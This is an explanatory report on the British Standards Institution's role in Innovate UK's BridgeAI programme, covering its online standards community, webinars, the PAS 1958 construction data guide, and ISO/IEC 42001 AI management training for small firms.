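# BSI's standards and assurance support in Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme

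## What is BridgeAI, and why was a standards body part of it?

BridgeAI is a British programme that helps businesses adopt artificial intelligence. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, launched it in April 2023. Its £100 million in funding came from Innovate UK's core budget and the Technology Missions Fund of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that Innovate UK is part of. Innovate UK delivers the programme with Digital Catapult, The Alan Turing Institute, the STFC Hartree Centre and the British Standards Institution (BSI). The first three work on digital technology, while BSI is the UK's national standards body.

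### The programme and its partners

Innovate UK chose four sectors in which it saw high potential for growth and little use of AI: agriculture and food processing; construction; the creative industries; and transport, warehousing and logistics. According to *Bridging the AI divide*, Innovate UK's review of the programme's first year, written by Digital Catapult, 13% of construction companies had adopted AI, against a national average of 15%. Only 11% of farmers had invested in agricultural technology of any kind. Size made a bigger difference, as 68% of large companies had adopted AI, compared with 15% of smaller ones. This gap helps explain why BSI aimed its support at small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

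The partners split the work according to what each already did. The third-year edition of Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide*, also by Digital Catapult, describes this work up to the end of 2025. Innovate UK ran eleven grant competitions, which paid AI developers to work with firms that had a problem to solve. Digital Catapult ran accelerators in which 43 startups built products to solve problems set by larger companies. The Hartree Centre, which specialises in supercomputing and data science, issued vouchers for up to £15,000 of its experts' time or up to £5,000 of computing. The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, lent SMEs a scientific adviser for up to 16 hours, and BSI took on standards.

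Most of the money went on grants. Innovate UK puts the grant total at £74.6 million by the end of 2025, and says the programme had supported more than 5,000 organisations by then. If all the grants came out of the original £100 million, about a quarter was left for everything else, including standards. The summary of the third-year review gives a figure of more than 820 funded projects, but the review's pages on grants list 417 projects and 824 organisations, so the larger figure appears to be the number of organisations.

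When Innovate UK announced the £100 million programme, it named Digital Catapult, the Hartree Centre and the Turing as key partners, but not BSI. By the first-year review, BSI was a full member of the consortium. A UK government press release from January 2025, *Government puts AI to work for bakers, road workers and more*, lists it alongside the other four.

### BSI's task and the reasoning behind it

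Innovate UK gave the standards work three aims: to provide clarity and guidance, to identify gaps where no suitable standard exists, and to speed up the writing of new standards. The guidance consisted of an online community, webinars, courses and consultancy. The work on new standards produced PAS 1958, a guide to data and information standards for the built environment.

The argument for this support is that firms hold back from AI partly because they or their customers distrust it. Innovate UK cited a KPMG UK study in which 82% of 3,000 respondents had concerns or difficulties that kept them from using AI. In construction, where projects are costly and risky, it found a general distrust of systems whose decisions people cannot follow. Firms' own efforts to use AI responsibly had not solved the problem. In a 2022 report by BCG and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 52% of respondents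 had a responsible AI programme, but more than 79% of that group said they had put it into practice only to a limited extent.

A standard is supposed to help here because it turns a principle such as "manage the risks" into a list of requirements that an outsider can check. A buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's methods can ask whether the supplier meets a named standard, and the supplier can prepare one answer for all its customers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says in *Shaping tomorrow*, the UK's digital standards strategy for 2026 to 2030, that standards are mostly voluntary and give guidance to businesses, certainty to suppliers and investors, and confidence to consumers. In the first-year review, Matilda Rhode, BSI's sector lead for AI and cyber security, argued that certification lets startups demonstrate their commitment to data governance, and that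 international standards help them build trust with investors, customers and supply chains.

The programme also had a legal reason to include a standards body, though it emphasised this less. In its white paper on AI regulation, the government preferred light-touch instruments and left the detail to each sector, so a small firm had no single AI law to consult about good practice. A voluntary standard could provide some of the missing guidance.

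Lack of trust may explain only part of firms' hesitation, which weakens the case for involving a standards body. In the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the barrier firms cited most often was that they had not identified a use for AI (71%), while 60% cited limited skills and expertise. Fewer cited ethical concerns, high costs or unclear regulation. A standard for managing AI would not help a haulier find a use for it. It probably offers more to a firm that already sells an AI product and has to convince wary customers than to one still wondering where to begin. However, three years into the programme, Innovate UK still listed lack of trust among the obstacles to moving from a pilot to everyday use, along with limited access to data and complicated regulation.

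### Standards, certificates and assurance

People often use these words loosely, but the differences matter for judging what BSI's support achieved. Suppose a ten-person company sells software that flags workers without hard hats in camera footage from building sites. A contractor thinking of buying it wants some reason to believe the company is competent.

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The company might pick ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control its work with AI. If the company does everything the standard requires, it conforms. It can declare this itself, but then the contractor has only the company's word for it.

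In certification, an independent body audits the company and, if satisfied, states in writing that it meets the standard. But the contractor may never have heard of that body, and anyone can issue a certificate. Accreditation addresses this problem. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, examines certification bodies and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial.

AI assurance is the broadest of the terms. A UK government press release of June 2026, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, defines it as "how we measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Certification is one way of doing that, and testing the hard-hat software on footage shot in rain or at dusk is another. An auditor who certifies the company to ISO/IEC 42001 checks how it manages AI but doesn't measure how often the software fails to detect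 a worker without a hard hat, and a careful contractor would want to know about both.

### BSI's several roles

BSI is both a public institution and a business. The government appoints it as the national standards body, and in that role it represents the UK in the European standards organisations and in the two international bodies that publish ISO/IEC 42001, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It also sells training, consultancy and certification, and has more than 77,500 clients worldwide. It has certified businesses to ISO/IEC 42001, including KPMG Australia.

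At a BridgeAI webinar for SMEs on ISO/IEC 42001, David Mudd, BSI's global head of assurance for digital trust, explained the standard and its benefits. Mike Edwards, BSI's global technical lead for training, then went through the requirements step by step. A small firm could therefore hear about the standard from the organisation that publishes the British edition, teaches courses on it, advises on how to adopt it and audits firms against it. This was convenient for the programme because one partner could cover the whole subject, but it also gave BSI a commercial interest in how it answered firms that asked whether they needed the standard.

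The same interest hangs over BSI's best-known evidence that firms need help. In BSI's *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), published on 28 October, it reported a poll of more than 850 business leaders in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Some 62% expected to increase their investment in AI over the next year. Only 24% said that their organisation had an AI governance programme. Among organisations with 250 or more staff the figure was 34%, so smaller ones must have come in below 24%. Other safeguards were also scarce:

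| Safeguard | Share of leaders reporting it |
|---|---|
| Formal processes to control the use of AI | 47% |
| A process for logging problems or inaccuracies | 32% |
| Processes to assess AI risks and the measures against them | 30% |
| A process for managing AI incidents | 29% |
| Monitoring of employees' use of AI tools | 24% |

BSI sells services that would fill this gap, which is a reason to read the figures closely but not to dismiss them. They are self-reported and cover seven countries, not only the UK. Nearly twice as many leaders reported formal processes as reported a governance programme, so the results depend heavily on how respondents understood "programme". The trend is even less reliable. BSI says the share with formal processes rose from 15% to 47% in six months, but the February poll covered a different set of countries, including India, and it would be surprising if companies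 had changed how they run themselves that quickly. The level is easier to believe because it is consistent with a survey that BSI did not carry out. In that 2022 survey of 1,200 executives, cited by Innovate UK, many companies were building AI ethics into their business practices, but fewer than a quarter of those had put the principles into operation.

### What BSI offered, and when

BSI's support came in stages that grew more demanding, from reading and discussion to courses and then to work inside individual firms.

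- 2023 to 2024: BSI set up the BridgeAI Standards Community, an online space where SMEs could look for relevant standards. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, during this first year.
- 2024 to 2025: Free courses on standards followed. In Innovate UK's *Digital Standards Training*, the instructor-led dates run until July 2025.
- By the end of 2025: BSI had added a qualification in AI management and had given free consultancy to 20 SMEs.
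- February 2026: Innovate UK's *AI Management Practitioner Training* offered instructor-led dates between 16 and 20 February. The same month BSI was inviting firms to a launch webinar for PAS 1958, under the title BSI's *Digital transformation for construction SMEs* (2026).

### Where BridgeAI stands in late 2026

Innovate UK now treats the years since 2023 as BridgeAI's first phase, and marked their end with a showcase in London in March 2026. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI three years on* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and senior figures from Innovate UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council discussed governance and risk management at length, and that the organisers promised that the work would continue. The government had already announced plans for a larger programme at the Autumn Budget of 2025. In its one-year update, the UK government's *AI Opportunities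 Action Plan* (2026) refers to helping thousands of businesses adopt AI before the end of the current Parliament.

According to details released on 8 June 2026, BridgeAI will receive £100 million in addition to its original funding. British AI companies and businesses that might use their products will apply together for grants to test advanced tools in live operations. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), updated two days later, confirmed the expansion as part of more than £200 million for AI adoption.

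This programme covers the eight sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy, such as advanced manufacturing, financial services and life sciences. These include the creative industries, but not agriculture, construction or transport as sectors in their own right, so PAS 1958 now serves an industry that is no longer a named priority. The emphasis has also shifted towards helping AI companies grow. Innovate UK talks about reducing the risk of first-of-a-kind deployments and developing applications that many customers can adopt.

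It is unclear whether BSI has a part in the new phase. The UK government promised "support on skills, AI assurance and practical help" alongside the money, which sounds like the work BSI had been doing, but it did not name BSI. It turned to a new consortium with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, for guidance on assurance, and it has set up a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. In September 2026 Innovate UK's *BridgeAI*, the programme's main web page, still listed BSI as a partner. It also still described the four original sectors, so the list may be out of date.

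Some of BSI's offers continued after the first phase. The Standards Community was still taking registrations in July 2026, and Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Standards Community* describes it as open indefinitely. One self-paced course on digital standards remained available after the dates for taught sessions had passed. In April 2026, BSI's *Innovate UK's BridgeAI Programme* still invited firms to book free consultancy, though the last advertised dates for the AI management qualification were in February.

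## How did BSI help small firms find the standards that matter to them?

Small firms that want to follow good practice in AI first have to work out which standards apply to them, and few have anyone whose job is to do that. BSI helped mainly through an online community, a series of webinars and PAS 1958, a free guide for construction.

### What small firms found difficult

BSI's listed BridgeAI activities include research on the difficulties SMEs have in adopting AI, but Innovate UK has published little of what BSI learned. The standards chapter of Innovate UK's first-year review describes the services BSI was setting up and contains no findings about the four sectors. Those findings appeared a year later, on a single page of the second-year review, as general impressions from working with SMEs, with no figures for how many firms raised each point.

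| Sector | Difficulty with data or standards | Other main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Poor data quality, and often little awareness of data standards | Getting software to work together |
| Construction | A huge number of standards to comply with | Liability |
| Transport | Distrust between operators and service providers over sharing data | Liability and security |
| Creative industries | Scarce or poor data, and often little awareness of data standards | Intellectual property and copyright |

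Construction firms were already well aware of standards and asked for simplification. Farms and creative firms had nearly the opposite problem. A farm that keeps its yield records in two apps, under different names for the same field, may not know that a standard for organising data exists. A long reading list might help that farm, but it would make the construction firms' problem worse.

Standards can do less about the concerns in the right-hand column. For example, they can help a haulier and a warehouse operator describe their data in the same way, but contracts and the law determine who pays when a forecast based on that data is wrong. A designer who worries that an AI company has copied her work also has to rely on contracts and the law.

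Firms in all four sectors wanted a guide to the standards relevant to adopting AI, along with practical advice and case studies from companies that had already used those standards. They were mostly asking for help with existing standards, not for new ones.

### The BridgeAI Standards Community

BSI first tried to help small firms find relevant standards through the Standards Community, which it designed to let them look by sector, by what they wanted to use AI for and by how far they had got with the technology. A theatre company buying its first AI tool would therefore start in a different place from a software developer training its own model.

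Any SME in the four sectors can join by registering online and confirming its email address. The site covers standards on AI, data governance, risk management, software development and ethics, as well as data standards specific to each sector. It also has case studies, articles and events, and Innovate UK says members can use it to contact each other and BSI's experts.

The community had about 400 members at the time of the second-year review, and more than 500 SMEs according to a case study in Innovate UK's third-year review. It had clearly grown, but the two figures may not be directly comparable, since several members could come from one company. Five hundred firms would be about a tenth of the organisations that Innovate UK says BridgeAI supported. Registering takes only a few minutes, so the total is a poor measure of how many firms went on to use the material.

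The clearest account of a result comes from Ingleton Wood, which works in construction. Luke Moore, who manages its building information, called the community "the number one influence in the development of our Company AI Use Policy". He also found the webinar slides useful for explaining to colleagues which points mattered in their sector. The policy is a modest result, since it is internal and a client would have to trust the firm that staff follow it.

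Foods Connected, which sells software for managing food supply chains, joined the community to explore AI governance, data standards and innovation management. With a BridgeAI grant, it worked with the food producer Finnebrogue on a chatbot that answers questions about complex documents such as product specifications. The prototype cut the time to find information from hours to seconds. Innovate UK says its own funding and BSI's guidance and training enabled the company to build AI into its platform much earlier than planned. The grant probably had the most effect on the timing, but the account does not distinguish the community's contribution from that of the other support.

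EcoGPX valued contact with people as much as the documents. Its founding director, Alex Boyd, said that expert clinics and discussions with other members had helped it tighten its data governance, and that introductions had led to collaborations and pilots. Innovate UK chose these testimonials for reports promoting the programme, so they are better evidence of what an active member could gain than of what most members gained.

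### The AI Standards Hub

The community was BSI's own service for SMEs in BridgeAI's sectors. It was separate from the UK's AI Standards Hub, which BSI runs with The Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The Hub already existed when BridgeAI began, and the programme gave firms access to its expertise. Researchers at the Turing drew on the Hub for work on AI governance and regulation in the same sectors.

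The *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* by OXIL, an outside organisation, assessed the Hub's six-month pilot on eight dimensions drawn from the Hub's own account of how its activities were meant to lead to its goals. The evaluators used the partners' monitoring reports to government and other material. They compared several sources where they could, because few people had answered some questions and those who took part might have been unusually favourable.

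OXIL found that the pilot had increased awareness of AI standards and made a strong start towards its long-term goals. OXIL expected real-world effects only in the medium and long term. Six months is too short to expect much more, but a firm can be aware of standards without changing how it works. The finding also can't be assumed to hold for the BridgeAI community, for which Innovate UK's annual reviews give only membership figures and testimonials.

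### The webinars

BSI's webinars gave firms a shorter introduction. Innovate UK's *AI Standards for SMEs* advertised one on the benefits of AI standards and the support BSI could provide. Climbing Turn, a very small software agency, attended and now plans to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its product, StageSwift, helps touring theatre, dance and orchestra companies plan their schedules, and includes an AI agent that answers questions about past tours. Innovate UK doesn't say whether the firm has started adopting the standard.

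Another session, described in Innovate UK's *AI assurance*, lasted 70 minutes and focused on risk, cybersecurity and data security. Steve Watkins, who chairs a standards committee on information security and privacy, outlined the relevant standards, and Milan Patel of Microsoft covered those still being written. The government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit presented its AI Assurance Toolkit. The organisers also promised that a BridgeAI grant winner would describe building assurance into its work. The range was useful because firms could hear about both standards and other ways of showing that an AI system deserves trust.

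The webinar on data quality was probably the most relevant one for farms and creative firms. It covered ISO/IEC 5259, a six-part series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The agenda in BSI's *AI data quality governance for SMEs* gave 20 minutes to the six parts and 15 to data problems in BridgeAI's sectors. With little more than three minutes spent on each part, a farmer could learn that the series existed and roughly what it was for, but would need more help to apply it.

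By the second-year review, the programme's webinars, including those run by the Turing, had drawn a total audience of more than 1,500. A later BSI session seems to have covered managing innovation. One construction firm said afterwards that "this standard" would help its staff see their jobs as creative and develop their own ideas. BSI's latest webinars for BridgeAI appear to be two on PAS 1958, held on 1 October 2025 and 24 March 2026.

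### Research on bias

BSI also ran a research project called Bias in AI Standards, with contributions from the farming company FarmSmarter. FarmSmarter makes a phone app that identifies crop diseases from photographs and advises smallholders, particularly in West Africa. Bias matters to the company because a model trained on crops in one region may do badly in another, and it was already looking at how to adapt its model for Europe and South America, where conditions differ. Innovate UK mentions the research in one sentence and doesn't explain what it covered, what FarmSmarter contributed or whether BSI published any results, so the project can't be counted as guidance that other small firms could use.

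### How PAS 1958 came about

PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that a sponsor pays BSI to develop faster than a full British Standard. Innovate UK and BSI held workshops with construction professionals, and Innovate UK then sponsored PAS 1958. *Building the AI standards landscape* (2025), by nima, a UK body that promotes good information management in the built environment, reports that the workshop participants concluded no new standards were needed. They wanted a clearer account of how existing ones related to each other.

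nima gives three examples of standards whose relationship was unclear. The ISO 19650 series deals with managing information about buildings and infrastructure, ISO 16739-1 defines an open format for exchanging digital models of buildings, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. A firm that wants an AI tool to read its building models might need to know about all three. Emma Hooper, in *RLB Digital’s Emma Hooper authors new built environment standard*, explains that professionals wanted to avoid working out these connections afresh on every project.

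Hooper was the guide's technical author. She is head of information management strategy at the consultancy RLB Digital and vice-chair of nima. According to the trade magazine Construction Management, Dan Rossiter, BSI's sector lead for the built environment, was a co-author. BSI set up a steering group that included several other nima volunteers and met several times in early 2025 to decide what the guide should cover.

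The public could comment on the draft from 10 September to 9 October 2025. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Have your say on a new standard for the built environment* (2025) described it as a standard for SMEs and invited them to help shape it. BSI held its October webinar during this period so that firms could question the people writing the guide before commenting.

BSI published PAS 1958 in March 2026. The reseller en-standard.eu (2026) lists its release date as 9 March, while IHS (2026) says it came into effect on 31 March. The earlier date fits better with Construction Management's *BSI publishes PAS 1958 and digital twin standards* (2026), which reported the publication before the launch webinar on 24 March.

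### What the guide contains, and how a small contractor might use it

BSI's *Built environment. Data and information standards landscape. Guide* is a free 70-page download. According to its scope clause, it explains the key concepts in existing data and information standards, shows how those concepts connect and indexes the standards. It also identifies opportunities for further standardisation. The index includes British, European and international standards, and some from other industry bodies.

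The aim is to organise the subject by concept so that readers don't have to study each standard separately. Digital Construction Week's *Calling all information managers! An introduction to PAS 1958:2026*, a conference session announcement, compares the result to the picture on a jigsaw box. It also describes a shift from managing information project by project to treating it as something the whole organisation owns.

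A 15-person contractor that refurbishes schools might want a chatbot to answer site managers' questions from its drawings, specifications and maintenance records. During a trial, the chatbot could give the wrong fire rating for a door because the company's files contain two versions of the door schedule and neither is marked as out of date.

The contractor could start with the concepts in PAS 1958 that concern the status and approval of information. It could then see how they connect to others, such as responsibility for a document as it passes from the designer to the builder, and use the index to find the relevant standards, likely the ISO 19650 series. BSI says the guide does not cover how to meet the standards it refers to, so the contractor would have to obtain the standard and decide what to do, perhaps with a consultant. It might settle on one naming rule and one folder for approved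 documents across all its projects, and then reload the chatbot with only those documents.

This would save the contractor some searching, but only if someone there has time to read 70 pages about information management. Innovate UK promoted the guide to SMEs, but the guide's scope clause lists its audience as people responsible for information management, software developers, industry bodies and those who write standards. In a small building firm, the owner may have to handle information management alongside other work. BSI's launch webinar included a talk on what the guide meant for SMEs "on the ground", but the only SME on its expert panel was BOHM, a startup that had developed a product in BridgeAI's accelerator, rather than a building contractor.

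Some of the benefit may reach small firms indirectly. nima suggested that training providers could build courses around concepts instead of individual standards, and that BSI could use the guide to remove conflicts when it revises the standards. Those revisions would come closer to the simplification construction firms had asked for, since PAS 1958 leaves every existing standard in place.

### What PAS 1958 does for AI

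Firms cannot be certified to PAS 1958 because it offers guidance and sets no requirements of its own for an auditor to check. Rossiter told Construction Management that it isn't a standard an organisation should "conform to" under a contract, and Hooper said it was not meant to be referenced directly on projects. A contractor whose client wants a certificate will need to choose another standard.

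The industry already had too many standards and was unlikely to welcome more obligations. Rossiter stressed that the guide would not add any or make certification harder.

PAS 1958 is connected with AI through data. On its page for the guide, BSI says that PAS 1958 helps businesses prepare for AI, and argues that incorrect or inconsistent information becomes a greater risk as AI generates more information. This is plausible in the school contractor's case, where better records would have prevented the mistake. But the chatbot could still misread a correct door schedule, and the contractor can't learn from a guide to data and information standards how often that happens or who should check the answers. The guide also doesn't settle who would be liable if the wrong door were installed. Innovate UK had identified this concern about liability as a significant barrier to change in construction.

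## What does ISO/IEC 42001 ask of a firm, and how did BSI teach it?

BSI built its AI courses for BridgeAI around ISO/IEC 42001, which, unlike PAS 1958, can lead to a certificate. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is 51 pages long and still current. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, including sole traders. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, adopted it without changes in March 2026. National bodies, including the UK's, had until September to do the same, according to the foreword to the European edition.

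### How the standard fits together

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain its requirements. Annex A lists 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its current level, such as a rule, a regular check or a piece of software. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice.

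ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same clause numbers and headings as other ISO management-system standards. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes a way to organise accountability for applications built on language models, describes it as sharing a template with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A firm that has an information security system will therefore already have written policies, assigned roles and run internal audits, though for security rather than AI.

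At a BSI webinar, Shepherd (2024), in *Implement ISO 42001*, matched the clauses to the documents a firm would produce:

| Clause | What the firm does | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decides what the system covers | Scope |
| 5. Leadership | Sets a policy and assigns responsibility | AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Assesses risks and impacts, and chooses controls | Risk register, impact assessments, statement of applicability |
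| 7. Support | Provides people, skills and information | Data handling policy |
| 8. Operation | Puts the plans and controls into practice | Updated risk register |
| 9 and 10. Evaluation and improvement | Audits, reviews and corrects the system | Audit programme and reports, management review |

Shepherd listed the statement of applicability under operation, but it appears under planning here because clause 6.1.3 requires a firm to produce it when choosing its controls.

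### The steps, with an illustration

A ten-person construction firm that refurbishes old shops might, for example, pay for an AI tool that reads incoming project documents and files them under headings such as drawings, invoices and safety.

**Scope (clause 4).** The firm works out what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in that use and what its role is. A company that develops AI will have more to do than one that only uses it, because the role helps determine which requirements and controls apply. The construction firm is a user, and it defines the scope as the use of the filing tool on all its projects. Firms set the scope themselves, so a narrow one could leave out the AI that a client cares about most.

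**Leadership and policy (clause 5).** The owner has to establish an AI policy that suits the firm's purpose and commits the firm to meeting applicable requirements and improving its AI management system. She also has to make someone responsible for meeting the standard and for reporting to her on the system's performance. In a firm this small, the office manager could do both.

**Risk assessment (clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2).** The firm decides what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies its risks, judges how likely and how serious each one is, and ranks them, using a method that would give comparable results if repeated. One risk is that the tool files an asbestos survey under general correspondence and the site manager doesn't see it before work starts. The owner considers this unlikely but very serious, and puts it at the top of the register.

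In the **impact assessment (clause 6.1.4)**, the firm considers what the AI system could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A missing asbestos survey would affect the workers who drill into the ceiling and anyone else in the building who breathes the dust. The impact assessment comes after the choice of controls in the text, but ISO/IEC let firms do the work in a different order and use it when judging risks. That would make sense here, since the harm to workers is what makes the risk so serious.

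Under clause 6.1.3, the firm decides which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any. BSI's training brochure (2024) correctly calls the 38 controls optional, but the comparison is compulsory. The firm must also record its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including some controls and excluding others.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the titles of many controls in a comparison of its own AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For the asbestos risk, the firm chooses control A.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring". The office manager will check where the tool has put every document from a surveyor and, each Friday, where it has put 20 others picked at random. The firm excludes the control on acquiring data for AI development because it doesn't train the model. The owner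 then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

**Operation (clauses 7 and 8).** The firm makes sure the office manager has the time and skills for the checks, and carries them out. It also repeats its assessments, for example when the supplier changes the tool. An auditor would need to see the log of checks as well as the policy that promises them. The log would show the date, the number of documents examined, any errors and who corrected them.

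**Internal audit (clause 9.2).** Someone now has to examine whether the system meets the standard and the firm's own rules. The office manager shouldn't audit her own checks, but a colleague or a paid outsider can. Suppose the audit finds that the log is blank for two weeks in August, when she was on holiday.

**Management review and correction (clauses 9.3 and 10.2).** The owner reviews the audit and decides what to change. Checking the documents from those two weeks would fix the immediate problem, but corrective action also means removing its cause. The firm therefore names a deputy to do the checks whenever the office manager is away.

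### The first courses

BSI began in 2024 with courses on broader subjects than AI. According to Innovate UK, SMEs could study ISO/IEC 27001 from June and ISO 31000, the international guidelines on managing risk of any kind, from late July. Each introductory course took about half a day as e-learning or a full day with an instructor. Each standard also had a two-day course on how to implement it.

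ISO 31000 was a sensible place to start for firms that had never managed risk systematically, and ISO/IEC 42001 uses its definition of a control with small changes. Daniel Lee, operations director of NACD, told Innovate UK he had learned that the processes he knew for compliance, health and safety, and project risk all followed the same principles. Ifeyinwa Kanu, who founded IntelliDigest, said the course had made her reflect on how important it is to keep a relevant risk register. Neither comment was specifically about AI, but a firm needs a working risk register before it can add the risks of a filing tool to it.

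### Five courses and a qualification

The AI courses followed in January 2025. Innovate UK's *AI Management Standards Training* offered five one-day online courses, each with an examination, free to SMEs in BridgeAI's four sectors. Anyone who passed all five earned BSI's AI Management Practitioner qualification, but firms could also choose single courses. BSI recommended taking them in this order:

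| Day | Course | Part of ISO/IEC 42001 it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundations: AI concepts and terms | Definitions, and the firm's role (clauses 3 and 4) |
| 2 | AI system impact assessment | Planning and carrying out impact assessments (6.1.4 and 8.4) |
| 3 | Risk management under ISO/IEC 23894 | Assessing and treating risks (6.1.1 to 6.1.3, 8.2 and 8.3) |
| 4 | Controls | Annex A and the statement of applicability (6.1.3) |
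| 5 | Requirements | The whole system, including leadership, audit, review and correction (4 to 10) |

Innovate UK said the first course covered a foundational standard for ISO/IEC 42001. In a brochure for Australian customers, BSI (2024) names the standard taught in that part of the qualification as ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the vocabulary that ISO/IEC 42001 uses.

The third course added AI to the general approach of ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations can't be certified to it. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) traces the new risks the standard addresses to the way AI learns from data, makes decisions by itself and interacts with the real world. The construction firm could use ISO 31000 to rank a misfiled survey alongside its other business risks. If it also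 considered how AI learns, it might ask whether the tool makes more mistakes when a new surveyor uses an unfamiliar layout.

The order of the week was a little awkward for beginners, who studied controls on Thursday but didn't get a full account of the requirements until Friday. Impact assessment, risk and controls had a day each, while scope, leadership, internal audit and management review had to share Friday. BSI sells separate two-day courses for people who will implement the standard or audit it internally. On its page for the qualification, *AI Management Practitioner*, BSI recommends one of these courses as the next step. Someone with the qualification should therefore understand the requirements and know how to assess a risk, but may have had little practice at running an audit.

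The free training places were worth a fair amount. In Malaysia, BSI (2025) charged 6,400 ringgit, roughly £1,100, for e-learning versions of the same five courses, though UK prices may differ. When BSI repeated the training in February 2026, participants had access to the standards only until the final exam, according to Innovate UK. A firm that then wanted to build a management system would presumably have to buy its own copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

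### How many firms took part

BSI had trained 88 organisations by the second-year review. By the end of 2025, Innovate UK counted 171 SMEs trained across ISO/IEC 27001, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001, and 37 organisations with the AI Management Practitioner qualification. The number trained had nearly doubled but was still only about 3% of the organisations that BridgeAI had supported.

The completion rate for the full qualification can't be calculated, because Innovate UK hasn't published how many firms set out to take it. The 37 firms that finished are 22% of the 171, but the 171 include firms that studied only information security or general risk management, some of them before the qualification was on offer. Others may have wanted just one of the AI courses, or may have been partway through, since BSI normally allows three years to pass all five parts. The final total is probably higher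 than 37, because the February 2026 courses came after the count.

Oscar Pais, the founder of Relo AI, took the practitioner course and told Innovate UK he hadn't seen "a more complete, thoughtful and detailed AI management system framework" than ISO/IEC 42001. He said the course had made him more willing to work from a standard, because a company without a clear path for introducing AI is "going to end up in a mess". This suggests the training can persuade a founder to take management seriously. Pais didn't say what Relo AI had changed as a result, and Innovate UK's figures cover attendance and qualifications, not what firms did afterwards.

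### Good management and a bad model

A firm can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still use an AI system that makes serious mistakes. In the illustration, the owner decides how much risk to accept. If she accepted one misfiled document in 20, a project with 400 documents would have about 20 misfiled. An auditor could still find that she had assessed the risk, arranged the checks and kept the log as the standard requires.

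Recent papers largely agree on this limit. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risks, notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no score for a particular system's risk. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) deals with AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis, and stresses that conforming to the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

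ISO/IEC 42001 gives firms reasons to test their AI systems. Annex A includes controls on verification and validation, monitoring and event logs, and a firm that leaves them out has to justify doing so. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK applied the standard to an AI assistant and chose metrics to monitor how well the assistant worked. But a firm still chooses what to measure and what result is good enough.

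A better reply is that test results soon go out of date, because a test covers one version of a model on one set of data and suppliers now update their models often. The construction firm might test its filing tool in March and receive a different model in April. With a working management system, someone would be responsible for noticing the change and testing again. This is a good argument for having both tests and a management system, but a certificate for the management system still isn't evidence about the model.

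Methods for examining the AI system itself already exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, for assessing a system step by step on fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. *CEDAR-42001* adds a separate diagnosis of the system to the results of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without changing those results. The construction firm could run a much simpler test by giving the tool 200 old documents whose correct folders are already known and counting the mistakes.

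*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that auditors check that management processes exist, but that the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are doing. This is slightly overstated, because clause 7.2 deals with competence. But the office manager could still show an auditor her BSI qualification without understanding why the filing tool keeps misreading one surveyor's reports.

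Some evidence suggests that adopting the standard is useful. *CORTEX* cites studies in logistics and clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These gains do not include lower error rates, and *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

### The burden on a small firm

Training alone takes a noticeable share of a small firm's time. If one person from the ten-person firm attended all five courses in a week, the firm would lose a tenth of its staff for that week, even if the places were free. It would then have to write the documents in Shepherd's list and keep them up to date. *SCOR* (2025), which proposes a framework for responsible AI, notes that smaller companies often struggle with the cost and complexity of continuous compliance, while multinationals can afford oversight boards and repeated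 audits.

The standard allows for this to some extent. ISO/IEC expect a firm's size and structure to influence its management system, and let the firm match the level of control to the risk. A firm that already has other management systems also has less work to do. TVS SCS UK began by comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with what it already had for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. But a small builder may have only its health and safety procedures to start from, so it may have to write more than a larger firm, with fewer staff to do it.

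*SCOR* recommends that small firms start with simple checklists or modest annual audits and do more as they grow or their AI becomes riskier. It also suggests sharing an ethics board with other firms and using public funding. BridgeAI funded training, and its separate courses let firms start small. Innovate UK advertised the impact assessment course as useful even without a full management system. Shepherd advised starting with the scope, policy and objectives and leaving internal audits until later.

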